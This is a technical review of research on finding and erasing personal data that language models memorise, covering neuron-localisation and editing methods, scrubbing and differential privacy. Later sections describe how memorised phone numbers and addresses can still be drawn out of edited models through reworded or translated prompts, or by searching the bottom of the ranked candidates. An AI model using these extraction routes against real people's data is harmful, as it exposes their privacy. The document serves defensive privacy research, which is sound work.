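Even if all the methods identified the same neurons, we would still need to know what those neurons do. A neuron may be involved in recall, be specific to one record, or hold that record, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

To show that a neuron is involved in recall, researchers have to switch it off and find that recall falls more than it does after an equal random edit. To show that the neuron is specific to one record, they also have to check that other memorised records survive, especially similar ones. If a neuron is specific to Ilse Varkonda's address, the model should still recall her colleagues' addresses when it is switched off.

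Showing that a neuron holds the record is much harder. A neuron could respond only to the name "Varkonda" and pass a signal to later neurons that produce "kestrel83". Switching off the first neuron would stop the leak without affecting anyone else's data, but the address would still be stored in the later neurons.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on two groups of 64 memorised sequences in a small model. When one attention head in the first layer was switched off, only 5 sequences in one group and 1 in the other could still be extracted. Switching off most of the other heads tested had little effect. One head is very unlikely to store nearly all of these sequences, so it probably has a more general function that recall depends on.

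One way to test where a model stores a memory is to swap parts between two versions of the model. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), researchers trained one-layer transformers on a set of sequences and replaced the whole set halfway through training. They then combined the feed-forward weights from just before the switch with attention weights from after it. If the attention weights held the original sequences, the combined model should no longer recall them.

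The researchers also froze the attention weights at successive points in training and trained only the feed-forward part. The models, particularly the larger ones, memorised better when the frozen weights came from later in training. This suggests that attention can help a model memorise by giving the feed-forward layer inputs that are easier to tell apart. Editing attention could then disrupt recall even if the feed-forward layer held the sequences.

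Another test is to plant a memory in known weights and see whether a localisation method finds them. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues point out in *LACUNA* (2026) that, without known weights, comparing a method's choices with those of an established attribution method would be circular, because it would show only whether the two methods agree.

### Two tests of localisation

*Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2024) is the first systematic comparison of localisation methods. It covers five methods, all applied to feed-forward neurons. One ranks neurons by their activations, another uses integrated gradients (as DEPN does), and a third zeroes each neuron in turn. The other two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, learn a mask over the neurons.

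Chang and colleagues use Hard Concrete, which has the same kind of gates as Chen and colleagues' masks, but they train the gates to preserve a sequence rather than suppress it. They close as many gates as they can while the model still reproduces the sequence, then select the neurons whose gates stay most open.

For the planting test, the researchers used 156 sentences about things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models could not have seen these sentences because their training data was older. For each sentence, the researchers took a fresh copy of the model, picked 0.1% or 1% of the feed-forward output vectors at random across all layers, and trained only those until the model had memorised the sentence. Each localisation method then selected a fixed share of the neurons in every layer, and its score was the proportion of the planted neurons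 it found.

All five methods did far better than random selection. The researchers planted a sentence in 0.1% of the neurons and let each method select 0.5%. In three of the four models, Hard Concrete found over 80% of the neurons they had used, compared with the 0.5% that random selection would find. But it selected five times as many neurons as the researchers had used, so at least four in five of its choices were wrong. A developer who switched off all of them would mostly disable neurons that had never been trained on the sentence.

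All the methods found a larger share of the planted neurons when there were fewer. Chang and colleagues note that a model may not need every neuron they trained, and a neuron that contributes nothing is impossible to find from the model's behaviour. With fewer neurons available, the model probably has to use a larger share of them. The test also confines each memory to a small set of neurons, which ordinary training does not do.

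The deletion test used sequences that the models had memorised during pretraining, including postal addresses, web addresses, poems and Bible verses. For each sequence, the researchers zeroed 0.1% or 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the lowest. They then measured how many tokens the model still predicted correctly, both in that sequence and in the other memorised sequences. The table gives the change in percentage points after zeroing 0.5%:

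| How the neurons were chosen | GPT2-XL, target | GPT2-XL, other sequences | Pythia-6.9B, target | Pythia-6.9B, other sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.1 | −4.8 | −57.7 | −14.7 |
| Slimming | −57.8 | −6.4 | −48.7 | −11.3 |
| Zeroing one at a time | −46.1 | −4.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Integrated gradients | −40.8 | −3.4 | −32.3 | −4.9 |
| Activation | −29.5 | −4.7 | −26.8 | −8.1 |
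| Random | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

This is strong evidence that the chosen neurons are involved in recall. Random neurons had almost no effect here, whereas in DEPN's test they lowered exposure about half as much as the chosen ones did. This may be partly because accuracy changes only if another token becomes more likely than the correct one, while exposure also reflects much smaller changes in probability.

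The evidence for specificity is weaker. In Pythia-6.9B, zeroing the neurons found by Hard Concrete lowered accuracy on the other sequences by a quarter as much as on the target. Integrated gradients did less harm to the other sequences but also removed much less of the target. The two methods are about equally specific in a fairer comparison, which uses different numbers of neurons to get a similar effect on the target. Zeroing 0.1% of the neurons with Hard Concrete lowered accuracy by 29.2 points on the target and 3.8 on the others, while zeroing 0.5% with integrated gradients lowered it by 32.3 and 4.9.

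Switching off the neurons for one postal address also substantially lowered accuracy on other postal addresses. Switching off those for a poem, a passage of Shakespeare or a Bible verse similarly lowered accuracy on the other two kinds of text, perhaps because web pages often collect quotations from all three. Chang and colleagues suggest that the methods may be too imprecise to find the neurons for a single address, or that the model may use the same neurons for many addresses, in which case no method could isolate the neurons for just one.

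The overlap between Chen and colleagues' two sets of dates fits the second explanation, but it could equally result from how they trained the masks.

Chang and colleagues then tested whether a single layer holds most of a memory. In GPT2-XL, they compared zeroing 0.1% of the neurons in 47 layers, about 300 neurons, with zeroing the same number in one layer, using integrated gradients to choose them. Spreading the edit over all the layers lowered accuracy on the target more than concentrating it in any one layer, except layer 1. Removing 300 neurons from layer 1 also badly damaged the other sequences, so this layer probably does general processing. These memories seem to depend on many layers, so the concentration of DEPN's located neurons in BERT's top layers looks less typical.

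### Why good localisation need not mean good editing

Hase, Bansal and colleagues argued in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that success at localisation and success at editing are uncorrelated. This challenges the many researchers who have treated a successful edit as proof that they found the right place. Boglioni and colleagues cite Hwiyeong Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) for a similar finding about unlearning.

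Suppose, for example, that "kestrel" leads the next most likely token by 5 points, and three neurons each add 2 points to its score. A method that correctly identifies one of the three and zeroes it reduces the lead to 3, so the model still writes "kestrel". Now suppose a fourth neuron, in the last layer, also fires on this prompt but has no effect on "kestrel". If we instead rewrite this neuron's output vector so that it subtracts 6 points from the score of "kestrel", the leak stops, although the first three neurons are unchanged.

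Choosing neurons carefully can still matter to an edit. In the earlier tests of REVS and of Hakimi and colleagues' method, rewriting random neurons achieved nothing. But a good neuron for editing only has to fire on the prompt and be able to strongly influence the target token, so the model may store the record elsewhere.

*LACUNA* tests the link between localisation and forgetting with synthetic personal data. Boglioni and colleagues divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and assigned each group a different random 5% of the weights in most of the model. They then continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on personal data mixed with ordinary text. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change all of them.

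They then used three existing methods to make the models forget half the groups. SimNPO trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely. AlphaEdit is a successor to MEMIT that edits selected feed-forward layers. MemFlex uses gradients to find modules where the data to forget and the data to keep have different effects, and changes only those modules.

Boglioni and colleagues measured precision as the chance that a randomly chosen weight assigned to the forgotten groups looks more strongly edited than a randomly chosen weight outside them. Guessing scores 0.5. In the test on email addresses with the smaller model, SimNPO scored highest of the three methods, at 0.515, even though the researchers scored each method by whichever of several rules favoured it most. An edit made with the correct weights already identified scored 0.915.

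SimNPO suppressed the email addresses almost as well as the edit with the correct weights, even though it chose weights hardly better than chance. This supports the argument of Hase and colleagues. However, the edit with the correct weights preserved more of the data the model was supposed to keep, so knowing the location can make an edit more selective even when it isn't necessary for suppression.

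*LACUNA* did not test DEPN, learned masks or JEPA-PRUNE, so its low scores do not show that privacy neurons are in the wrong place. It would also be a poor test of these methods, because it scatters each group over individual weights at random, and every neuron's output vector therefore contains about the same proportion of the group's weights. A method that selects whole neurons would score close to 0.5 however well it worked. Chang and colleagues' planting test suits such methods better, because it assigns whole output vectors to each sentence.

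Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary model may not store a memory in any small set of weights. If so, a localisation method can at best find a place where an edit interrupts recall.

### Attention and the passages that feed-forward edits miss

Most of these methods search only feed-forward layers, on the assumption that a model stores its memories there. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) tested attention instead, by switching off heads that seemed redundant. This reduced the reproduction of memorised sequences by 44% to 94% across three models and two benchmarks. The models predicted text at least as well as before on the benchmark used to choose the heads.

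Choosing attention heads by different criteria gave different sets but similar effects. The researchers conclude that memorisation is distributed across attention. The feed-forward layers may instead hold the text, with many attention heads needed to retrieve it. The researchers call their account of the mechanism correlational and leave tests of the feed-forward layers to future work.

In June 2026, Hakimi and colleagues estimated how often attention matters when feed-forward edits fail. They collected 6,831 sequences that they considered memorised by OLMo-7B and reported that edits to feed-forward neurons failed to suppress about 14% of them. Switching off the attention heads that contributed most suppressed 60% to 64% of the remaining sequences, or roughly 9% of the full set. Switching off these heads worked better when the continuation repeated tokens from the prompt.

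That last detail is consistent with attention heads copying text from the prompt. If the prompt contains the name Ilse Varkonda, they can copy "varkonda" into the address ilse.varkonda@brackmoor.example. Switching those heads off would prevent the copying, whether or not the model had memorised the address. Hakimi and colleagues describe attention as a fallback for edits and conclude that it does not cause most of the failures.

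The 14% figure is also doubtful. The same summary reports that four versions of the feed-forward edit together suppressed 96.5% of the sequences. If both figures refer to the same set, most of the 14% were suppressed by at least one version.

A later version of the paper gives a stronger reason for doubt. Hakimi and colleagues originally collected the sequences by supplying the true preceding tokens at every step, which overstates how much a model remembers. When they let OLMo-7B continue each prompt by itself, it closely reproduced only 634 of the 6,831 sequences, and its output typically matched the original for just two tokens. Many of the sequences behind the June figures were therefore not memorised in a way that an attacker could exploit, and the later version drops both figures.

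Feed-forward edits work much more widely on the 634 sequences that the model does reproduce. When limited to one fixed token, the method found no suitable neurons in 49 cases (8%). When it could choose among the passage's tokens, it found neurons in every case, and with up to 20 rewrites only 13 passages (2%) remained recoverable. Different versions of the edit also failed on different passages, so the failures seem to depend more on the edit than on where the model stores the text. But as the "kestrel" example shows, a feed-forward edit can suppress a token whose support comes from elsewhere in the model, so a 98% success rate doesn't prove that the feed-forward layers held those passages.

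## What the edits cost and how they compare with other defences

Most published edits to individual neurons remove a few dozen records at a time. A company answering deletion requests may need to remove thousands, so it matters how the edits' drawbacks and privacy protection change as the batch grows.

### Erasing 20, 100 and 1,000 phone numbers

Wu and colleagues used DEPN on BERT to erase three batches of phone numbers. Perplexity was 3.07 before each edit:

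| Phone numbers | Neurons zeroed | Exposure before | Exposure after | Fall in bits | Perplexity after | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 15.74 | 9.78 | 5.96 | 3.11 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 500 | 12.46 | 10.47 | 1.99 | 3.33 | 1.59 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 8.32 | 8.03 | 0.29 | 3.81 | 17.61 |

When the edit covered 20 numbers, it moved a number with average exposure about 62 times further down the model's list. When it covered 1,000, it moved such a number only 1.2 times further down, and perplexity rose by 24%.

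The larger batches include many numbers that BERT had barely memorised, which had less exposure to lose. But this doesn't explain the whole decline. In another test by Wu and colleagues, exposure fell by 2.01 bits for numbers that averaged 8.90, about seven times the drop for the batch of 1,000.

Neurons shared by many phone numbers would produce this pattern, because DEPN's voting favours them. In a batch of 20, a neuron that matters to only two or three numbers can still be among the 200 selected. In a batch of 1,000, most of the 2,000 selected neurons probably score highly for hundreds of numbers, and they are likely to help the model write phone numbers in general.

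Zeroing neurons that make phone numbers in general more likely barely reduces exposure, which measures how the memorised number ranks against other phone numbers. Suppose one neuron adds 2 to the log-probability of every ten-digit number, and another adds 3 to the log-probability of the true number alone. Zeroing the first lowers every number's log-probability by the same amount, so the true number keeps its rank. Only zeroing the second lowers its rank. But zeroing the first also makes the model worse at predicting phone numbers in ordinary emails, which raises perplexity.

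Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation. A control that edited 2,000 random neurons would also have been useful, because editing 200 random neurons lowered the exposure of the 20 numbers by about 3 bits.

### Re-tests by the makers of rival methods

Three groups have since run DEPN on larger models, each as a baseline for its own method. Shaaban and Elmahallawy, who developed JEPA-PRUNE, ran DEPN on five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. After the edits, the models ranked the true name first in only 2% to 7% of records, compared with 2% for guessing. But perplexity on new records rose by a factor of at least 26.

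*Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons* reports much milder effects on three models fine-tuned on synthetic texts. Shaaban and Elmahallawy also tested two of these models. In *Proactive Privacy Amnesia for Large Language Models*, Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two Llama models on the Enron emails and tried to extract the phone numbers of 468 people. They gave one point for each number recovered in full and averaged the total over three kinds of attack.

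The table sets some of these results beside DEPN's original test:

| Model | Data | Leakage before and after DEPN | Perplexity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Enron phone numbers | Exposure 15.74 → 9.78 | 1.01 |
| Gemma-2-2B | ai4privacy | True name ranked first, 40.9% → 3.0% | 258 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ai4privacy | True name ranked first, 12.3% → 2.7% | 1,474 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Synthetic texts, English prompts | MRR 0.62 → 0.49 | 1.15 |
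| Llama-2-7B | Enron phone numbers | 66.7 → 4.7 points | 4.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Enron phone numbers | 40.1 → 28.0 points | 1.7 |

(The 40.1 is the mean of the three attacks. The paper prints 2.3, apparently copied from its results for postal addresses.)

The two results for Llama-3.1-8B are so far apart that the researchers must have run DEPN quite differently. Shaaban and Elmahallawy adapted it from BERT to models that predict the next token. They kept the threshold from DEPN's published code, which selects every neuron scoring at least a tenth of a record's highest score, and zeroed the selected neurons up to a fixed limit. They don't report trying fewer neurons, although Wu and colleagues adjusted the number to suit the model.

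On Llama-3.2-1B and Yelp reviews, the threshold selected only about 50 neurons, but zeroing them multiplied perplexity by 756. Zeroing 1,311 random neurons raised it by 5%. Large models have a few units with extremely high activations on almost any text, and some models break without them. DEPN multiplies each neuron's gradient by its activation, so these units could score highly for every record and be selected in the vote. This may have happened here, and JEPA-PRUNE's specificity score is meant to avoid it. The broken Gemma model still produced 91 names from its training data, compared with 59 after JEPA-PRUNE.

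Kuo and colleagues changed DEPN more fundamentally by zeroing 10,000 units in the outputs of whole transformer layers, about 8% of all such units in Llama-2-7B. These units are coordinates of the residual stream, whereas DEPN edits feed-forward neurons. Each coordinate holds contributions from all the earlier layers, so zeroing it removes much more than one neuron's output. This makes their results weak evidence about DEPN itself.

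Hughes and colleagues, who developed PATCH, also tested APNEAP, which shifts activations instead of zeroing them. Perplexity stayed within one point of the original, but leakage, measured as recall, fell only from 10.9% to 7.1% on GPT2-Large and did not fall at all on Llama-3.2-1B. They describe the reductions as about 1 to 3 percentage points, although their table gives up to 3.8. These absolute drops are small, but APNEAP still removed more than a third of the leakage on four of the six models.

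The test also applied APNEAP lightly, raising the perplexity of GPT2-Medium by only 0.04, while PATCH raised it by about one point. In APNEAP's original experiments, larger edits raised perplexity more and protected phone numbers much better. Hughes and colleagues do not say how many neurons they shifted or how they chose the strength of the shift.

Each of these tests used essentially one setting for the older method, which could easily make it look destructive or ineffective. The testers also had a reason to prefer their own method. None of the tests shows how much DEPN or APNEAP can protect a recent model at a given perplexity.

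### Scrubbing the training text

Data scrubbing usually replaces each item of personal data with a marker such as "MASK". The automatic taggers that find these items miss some of them, and the markers can hide context that the model needs.

Shaaban and Elmahallawy compared scrubbing with pruning, using Gemma-2-2B and the ai4privacy dataset. The model fine-tuned on the original text ranked the true name first in 40.9% of records. Fine-tuning on scrubbed text instead reduced this share to 5.3%. Pruning 3.2% of the neurons in the original-text model with JEPA-PRUNE reduced it to 5.0%.

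The pruned model predicted new records better than the scrubbed model did. Its perplexity was 1.04 times that of the unpruned model, compared with 1.62 times for the scrubbed model. Part of this gap comes from the test, because a model trained on scrubbed text learns to predict "MASK" where the test records have a name. But the scrubbed model was also worse on tokens that were not personal data, where its ratio was 1.29 and the pruned model's was 0.82.

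The scrubbed model still wrote 56 names that occur in the original records. The tagger may have missed some of them, and others may be chance combinations. The model had also memorised much of the text around the names. A membership test distinguished its training records from new ones with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.95 for the unpruned model and 0.73 for the pruned one.

### Differential privacy and its guarantee

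Differential privacy works by capping the size of each training example's gradient and adding random noise at every step. If A is the training procedure, D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one example, and S is any set of possible models, differential privacy requires

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee, and δ is a small allowance for failure. For example, suppose training without Ilse Varkonda's email would produce a model that prints her address with a probability of one in a million. With ε = 8, including the email could raise that probability to at most about 0.3%, plus δ. With ε = 1, the limit would be about three in a million, plus δ.

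The differential privacy guarantee holds for every possible attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. Neuron editing has no such guarantee, because researchers have only tested it against particular attacks. But the differential privacy guarantee weakens when data is repeated. If ten emails contain the same address and each counts as a separate example, the bound for removing all ten uses 10ε, which makes it useless when ε = 8.

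Wu and colleagues compared DEPN with differentially private training on BERT. Times are relative to ordinary fine-tuning:

| Model | Exposure of 20 phone numbers | Perplexity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.74 | 3.07 | 100% |
| The same model after DEPN | 9.78 | 3.11 | 2.4% more |
| Differentially private fine-tuning | 3.12 | 5.43 | 181.4% |
| No training on Enron | 1.58 | 25.23 | none |

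Private training removed about 89% of the exposure that ordinary fine-tuning had added, and DEPN removed 42%. With a difference of 6.66 bits, an attacker working through the list would need about 100 times as many guesses against the private model as against the one edited with DEPN. But private training raised perplexity by 77%, compared with 1% for DEPN. Wu and colleagues do not state which privacy budget (ε) they used, so the comparison covers only one unknown point on the trade-off between privacy and accuracy.

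DEPN's time advantage also shrinks with larger batches. If the 0.76 hours for the 20-number edit is 2.4% of the fine-tuning time, ordinary fine-tuning took about 32 hours, and the 17.6-hour edit for 1,000 numbers took more than half as long. Another table in the paper lists 1.59 hours for the 20-number edit, which would put the 1,000-number edit at about a quarter of the fine-tuning time.

### PATCH with and without differential privacy

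Hughes and colleagues ran similar comparisons on six models and found that differential privacy degraded some models much more than others. With ε = 8, perplexity nearly doubled on Llama-3.2-1B, from 8.1 to 15.7, but rose only from 11.9 to 12.2 on Qwen3-1.7B. A smaller ε did not always reduce the measured leakage. On GPT2-Medium, recall was 1.0% with ε = 4 and 3.0% with ε = 1, so attacks that sample from an empty prompt are a noisy way to compare defences.

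PATCH beat differential privacy on GPT2-Large, leaving a recall of 1.8% compared with 5.4% for differential privacy with ε = 8. Differential privacy also raised perplexity from 9.1 to 12.0, a larger rise than PATCH caused. The attack used to measure recall gave the model only empty prompts, so PATCH could be much weaker against an attacker who knows part of a record.

Adding PATCH to differential privacy brought recall below 1% on every model, but the harm to text prediction varied. On GPT2-Small, recall fell from about 2% to under 0.5%, while perplexity rose from 18.3 to 19.5. On Qwen3-1.7B, the combination damaged the model's ability to predict text.

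On GPT2-Large, precision rose from 42% to about 80%, which is more worrying than the low recall suggests. Recall fell from 5.4% to about 1%, so the model wrote roughly a fifth as many real items as before. Because precision nearly doubled, the total amount of personal data in its output must have fallen to about a tenth. The edit therefore suppressed invented items more thoroughly than the real ones it was meant to remove.

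PATCH also undermines the formal guarantee, because it uses the training data to find the circuits it will cut, and the ε from training does not account for this second use. Hughes and colleagues recommend locating the circuits with a separate dataset when the guarantee matters, since an edit that doesn't depend on the private records leaves the guarantee intact.

### Forgetting one token and learning a false one

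Some defences change a trained model without first choosing neurons. Proactive Privacy Amnesia, the method of Kuo and colleagues, chooses a token within the secret and then retrains the model's weights on it. If Hᵢ is the model's loss on token i of the secret, the score of that token is

Dᵢ = (Hᵢ − Hᵢ₊₁)/Hᵢ

A token scores high when the token after it is much easier to predict. Suppose the tokens "kestrel", "83" and "@brackmoor" in an email address have losses of 4.0, 0.5 and 0.4. The first two then score 0.88 and 0.2, so the method picks "kestrel". The method trains the model in reverse to make that token less likely, then trains the model normally to give a made-up value for the same person.

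The table shows the results for phone numbers on Llama-2-7B. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, rated how well each model continued emails, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Defence | Points for recovered numbers | Perplexity | Email rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 16.2 | 5.0 |
| Training on a made-up number only | 20.2 | 14.6 | 5.2 |
| Training in reverse on the whole number | 0 | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | 1.1 |
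| DEPN, as adapted | 4.7 | 77.2 | 2.0 |
| Proactive Privacy Amnesia | 0 | 16.0 | 5.2 |

The result for phone numbers is excellent, but the choice of token contributed little to it. When Kuo and colleagues trained in reverse on the whole number and then added the made-up one, the model leaked almost nothing and had a perplexity of 16.3. Without the made-up number, forgetting only the chosen token raised perplexity to 298. Learning a replacement seems to repair most of the damage, whichever tokens the model forgets.

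The choice mattered more for postal addresses. There, forgetting the chosen token gave a perplexity of 19.5, compared with 33.6 for forgetting the whole address, with similar protection. Even so, the email rating fell from 5.0 to 3.6. Training on a made-up address alone protected nearly as well, with a risk score of 9.9 against 7.3, and kept the rating at 5.1. (The risk score gives partial credit for details such as the right city, and the original Llama-2 model, before any training on Enron, scored 16.0.)

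The collapse after training in reverse is also partly due to the setup. Kuo and colleagues ran that baseline for a full epoch, while Jang and colleagues, who proposed it, treat a passage as forgotten once its scores match those of unseen text. Stopping there may do much less damage.

Proactive Privacy Amnesia can also suppress a number too strongly. In a test of ten phone numbers, average exposure after the edit was 0.05 bits, compared with an expected average of about 1.44 for numbers the model had never seen. An exposure of 0.05 puts a number in the last 3% to 4% of the model's ranked list of candidates. An attacker who knew the developer had used this method could start from the bottom and skip nearly all the other candidates.

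### Other fine-tuning defences on hospital records

Szep and colleagues compared differential privacy with three other defences on models fine-tuned to write follow-up plans from German hospital discharge summaries. The first, UnDial, trains a model to match its own predictions, but with lower scores for the tokens it should forget. The second applies the same idea during fine-tuning. The third, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model on pairs of texts to prefer the text in each pair that has personal data masked.

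The attack supplied the 50 tokens before a patient's or doctor's name, plus the name's first letter. The table gives the number of correct completions from one training run of each model, with the number of different names in brackets. The task score measures how similar the model's plans are to the real ones:

| Training | Task score, 1B | Completions, 1B | Task score, 8B | Completions, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
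| No fine-tuning | 0.52 | 25 (15) | 0.40 | 83 (41) |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.71 | 91 (15) | 0.74 | 48 (29) |
| Differential privacy, ε = 6 | 0.70 | 30 (11) | 0.72 | 50 (29) |
| UnDial | 0.67 | 31 (13) | 0.64 | 51 (22) |
| DPO | 0.71 | 31 (13) | 0.70 | 3 (3) |

Over repeated runs, the 1-billion-parameter model completed an average of 45.6 names after ordinary fine-tuning and 27.3 after fine-tuning with differential privacy. Szep and colleagues conclude that even the best methods remove only about 40% of the leakage. But the model that had never seen these records completed 25 names, so most of the remaining 27 are probably common names that a model can guess from the first letter. Differential privacy may therefore have removed nearly all the leakage that fine-tuning added.

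On the larger model, DPO reduced completions to 3, far below the 83 from the model without fine-tuning, so it must also have suppressed names that the model could guess. It probably taught the model to avoid writing names in this setting. That is useful for follow-up plans, which don't need names, but would be a fault in a letter to a patient.

The defence applied during fine-tuning failed badly, with 6,841 completions of 142 different names. Combining differential privacy with DPO gave 34 completions, which was no better than using either method alone.

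These figures aren't directly comparable with those for neuron editing. Szep and colleagues trained UnDial on 6,000 names and tested it on other names, which is a harder test than checking whether a model has forgotten the data targeted for removal. They did not test any neuron-editing method.

### When to edit a model after training

Editing makes most sense when a developer finds a few leaks in a model already in use and has both its weights and the prompts that trigger the leaks. If the model memorised the data during pretraining, scrubbing the data or applying differential privacy would require retraining the model, which would be far too expensive. Editing the stored weights takes hours and adds no computation when the model runs, and the developer can undo the edit by keeping a copy of the original weights.

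A developer who fine-tuned a model may be able to remove the personal data from the records and repeat the fine-tuning. JEPA-PRUNE requires a second adapter trained on records without the real personal data, so a developer who uses it already has a possible replacement. The developer might still prune the original because the pruned model may predict new records better than the replacement, as it did on Gemma-2-2B.

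Differential privacy is the better choice when the developer knows before training that the records are sensitive and needs a guarantee against unknown attacks. Scrubbing the training text is a sensible first step in either case. For a batch of 1,000 phone numbers, DEPN took at least a quarter as long as fine-tuning and barely lowered their exposure. The developer would do better to spend that time retraining on scrubbed text.

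## Whether the data can be recovered after the edit

Researchers mostly measure leakage from edited models with the prompts they used to make the edit, or with very similar ones. Someone who wants Ilse Varkonda's address can reword the prompt or write it in another language. If they have the model's weights, they can also look for the address in its middle layers. Further training or compression may restore the address even if nobody is trying to recover it.

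### Reworded prompts

Wu and colleagues tested DEPN, which zeroes the neurons that contribute most to a leak, with six different prompts. In the training data, all the phone numbers in this test followed the words "Contact me at". The last column converts the fall in exposure into the model's ranking of possible numbers, where each bit doubles the rank:

| Prompt | Exposure before | Exposure after | Fall in bits | Rank multiplied by |
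|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Contact me at" | 12.52 | 9.77 | 2.75 | 6.7 |
| "Contact me at :" | 11.20 | 9.40 | 1.80 | 3.5 |
| "Contact me:" | 12.50 | 9.68 | 2.82 | 7.1 |
| "Call me at" | 12.31 | 11.82 | 0.49 | 1.4 |
| "My phone number is" | 13.41 | 12.96 | 0.45 | 1.4 |
| "You can call me at" | 13.04 | 12.84 | 0.20 | 1.1 |

Exposure fell for all six prompts, and Wu and colleagues conclude that DEPN is robust to changes of wording. But exposure fell substantially only for the three prompts that begin with "Contact me". If all 10¹⁰ ten-digit numbers are possible, the edit moved a number with average exposure from about rank 1.7 million to 11.5 million for "Contact me at", but only from about 1.19 million to 1.36 million for "You can call me at".

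An attacker could cancel the effect of the edit by changing the prompt. The prompt "My phone number is" gives an exposure of 12.96 on the edited model, which is higher than the 12.52 that the training phrase gave on the original model.

DEPN probably generalises poorly to other wordings because it scores neurons only on the passages that leak. Prompts that begin with "Contact me" are likely to activate many of the same neurons, but "You can call me at" may produce the phone number through different ones. Dai and colleagues reduced this problem for facts by keeping only neurons that scored high across several wordings.

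The test is also weak. Before the edit, all six average exposures were below 15, the threshold Wu and colleagues use for memorised numbers, and a preference for Houston's area code could account for about 11 bits. The reworded prompts may therefore have drawn out little memorised data even before the edit. The test also had no random-neuron control. In Wu and colleagues' earlier comparison, which started from a higher exposure, switching off random neurons lowered exposure by 3.06 bits, more than DEPN did with any of these prompts.

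REVS, which rewrites neurons' output vectors so that chosen tokens drop in rank, did much better in a test by Ashuach and colleagues. They planted each invented social security number in five different sentences, written in the style of tax documents, medical records and similar texts. They then edited the model using one sentence per number and tested it with the other four. The table gives capped rank scores out of 100, where higher means better hidden:

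| Model | Method | Prompt used for the edit | Four other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | REVS | 98.9 | 89.7 |
| GPT-J | REVS | 99.95 | 80.2 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.5 | 61.2 |

If every number were either well hidden or still the model's top prediction, a score of 89.7 would mean that about one in ten of the other prompts still produced the number, and a score of 80.2 would mean about one in five.

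The edit did not use the four other prompts, but the model had trained on all five sentences, so each of these prompts was a strong cue for the number. This makes the test demanding in one respect. But it doesn't show how the edited model would respond to a question an outsider might write, such as a simple request for a person's social security number.

Ashuach and colleagues report no such score for the email addresses that the models had memorised during pretraining, and they don't explain why. The reason may be that a test of generalisation needs at least two prompts that lead to the same address before the edit. When they collected the addresses, they checked each one only with the text that preceded it in the training data. Many of these addresses occur in a large number of files, so a search of the training data would probably turn up more prompts. So far, the best evidence that REVS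 still works when prompts are reworded comes only from planted numbers.

### Prompts in other languages

A model can reveal personal data from an English document when the prompt is in another language. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, measured how often this happens in unedited models. They took 4,695 email addresses, 3,000 phone numbers and 9,005 Twitter handles from web pages in the Pile, and translated the 200 tokens before each item into French, Italian, Spanish and German. A web search for 600 of the translated passages found no matches, so the models had probably never seen them.

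The table gives the number of correct items after the English prompts and, for the other four languages, the number of correct items as a percentage of the English figure:

| Model | Email, English | Email, others | Phone, English | Phone, others | Twitter, English | Twitter, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 442 | 12–16% | 256 | 0.4–2% | 694 | 23–38% |
| GPT-J | 726 | 15–17% | 495 | 1–4% | 1,020 | 33–44% |
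| Llama-3.2-3B | 329 | 56–59% | 388 | 14–29% | 548 | 71–91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 328 | 59–69% | 285 | 4–21% | 591 | 61–81% |

Llama and Qwen, which were trained on many languages, keep a much larger share of their leaks than GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which were trained mainly on English. Nazare and colleagues conclude that multilingual models store personal data in a form that several languages share.

Guessing could explain part of this pattern. A translation keeps people's names, and a model can often build a Twitter handle or an email address from a name in any language. Phone numbers are much harder to guess, and they survived translation least often. Llama and Qwen may not have trained on these web pages, so guesses may make up more of their English results than of GPT-J's. Still, Llama-3.2-3B gave 111 correct phone numbers after French prompts, which are hard to explain as guesses unless the prompt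 contained a similar number.

The exact wording of the prompts mattered a great deal, even in English. When Nazare and colleagues paraphrased the English prompts freely, the models revealed only about a quarter to a third as many email addresses and Twitter handles. Free paraphrases in the other languages yielded about a tenth as many. A model may therefore fail to answer a paraphrase whether or not an edit worked, so testers need to run the same prompts on the original model, as Wu and colleagues did.

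In *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons*, researchers fine-tuned three models on English texts about invented people and then asked about those people in six languages. They used DEPN and the English texts to find privacy neurons. They zeroed these neurons and measured mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is higher when the correct tokens rank nearer the top. MRR fell by 23.2% in English but by only 10.0% to 13.8% in the other five languages.

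The gap between languages depends on the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, MRR fell by 21% in English and by 8% to 14% in the other languages, as calculated from the detailed results. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, it fell by 19% in English and by 16% to 19% in the other languages, so an edit based on English text worked almost equally well in every language.

The researchers' own method, MPNC, zeroes both the privacy neurons that all the languages share and those specific to one language. This lowered MRR by an average of 23.3% to 31.6% across the six languages, depending on the model. Zeroing the shared neurons had the largest effect. Perplexity rose by 4% to 12%.

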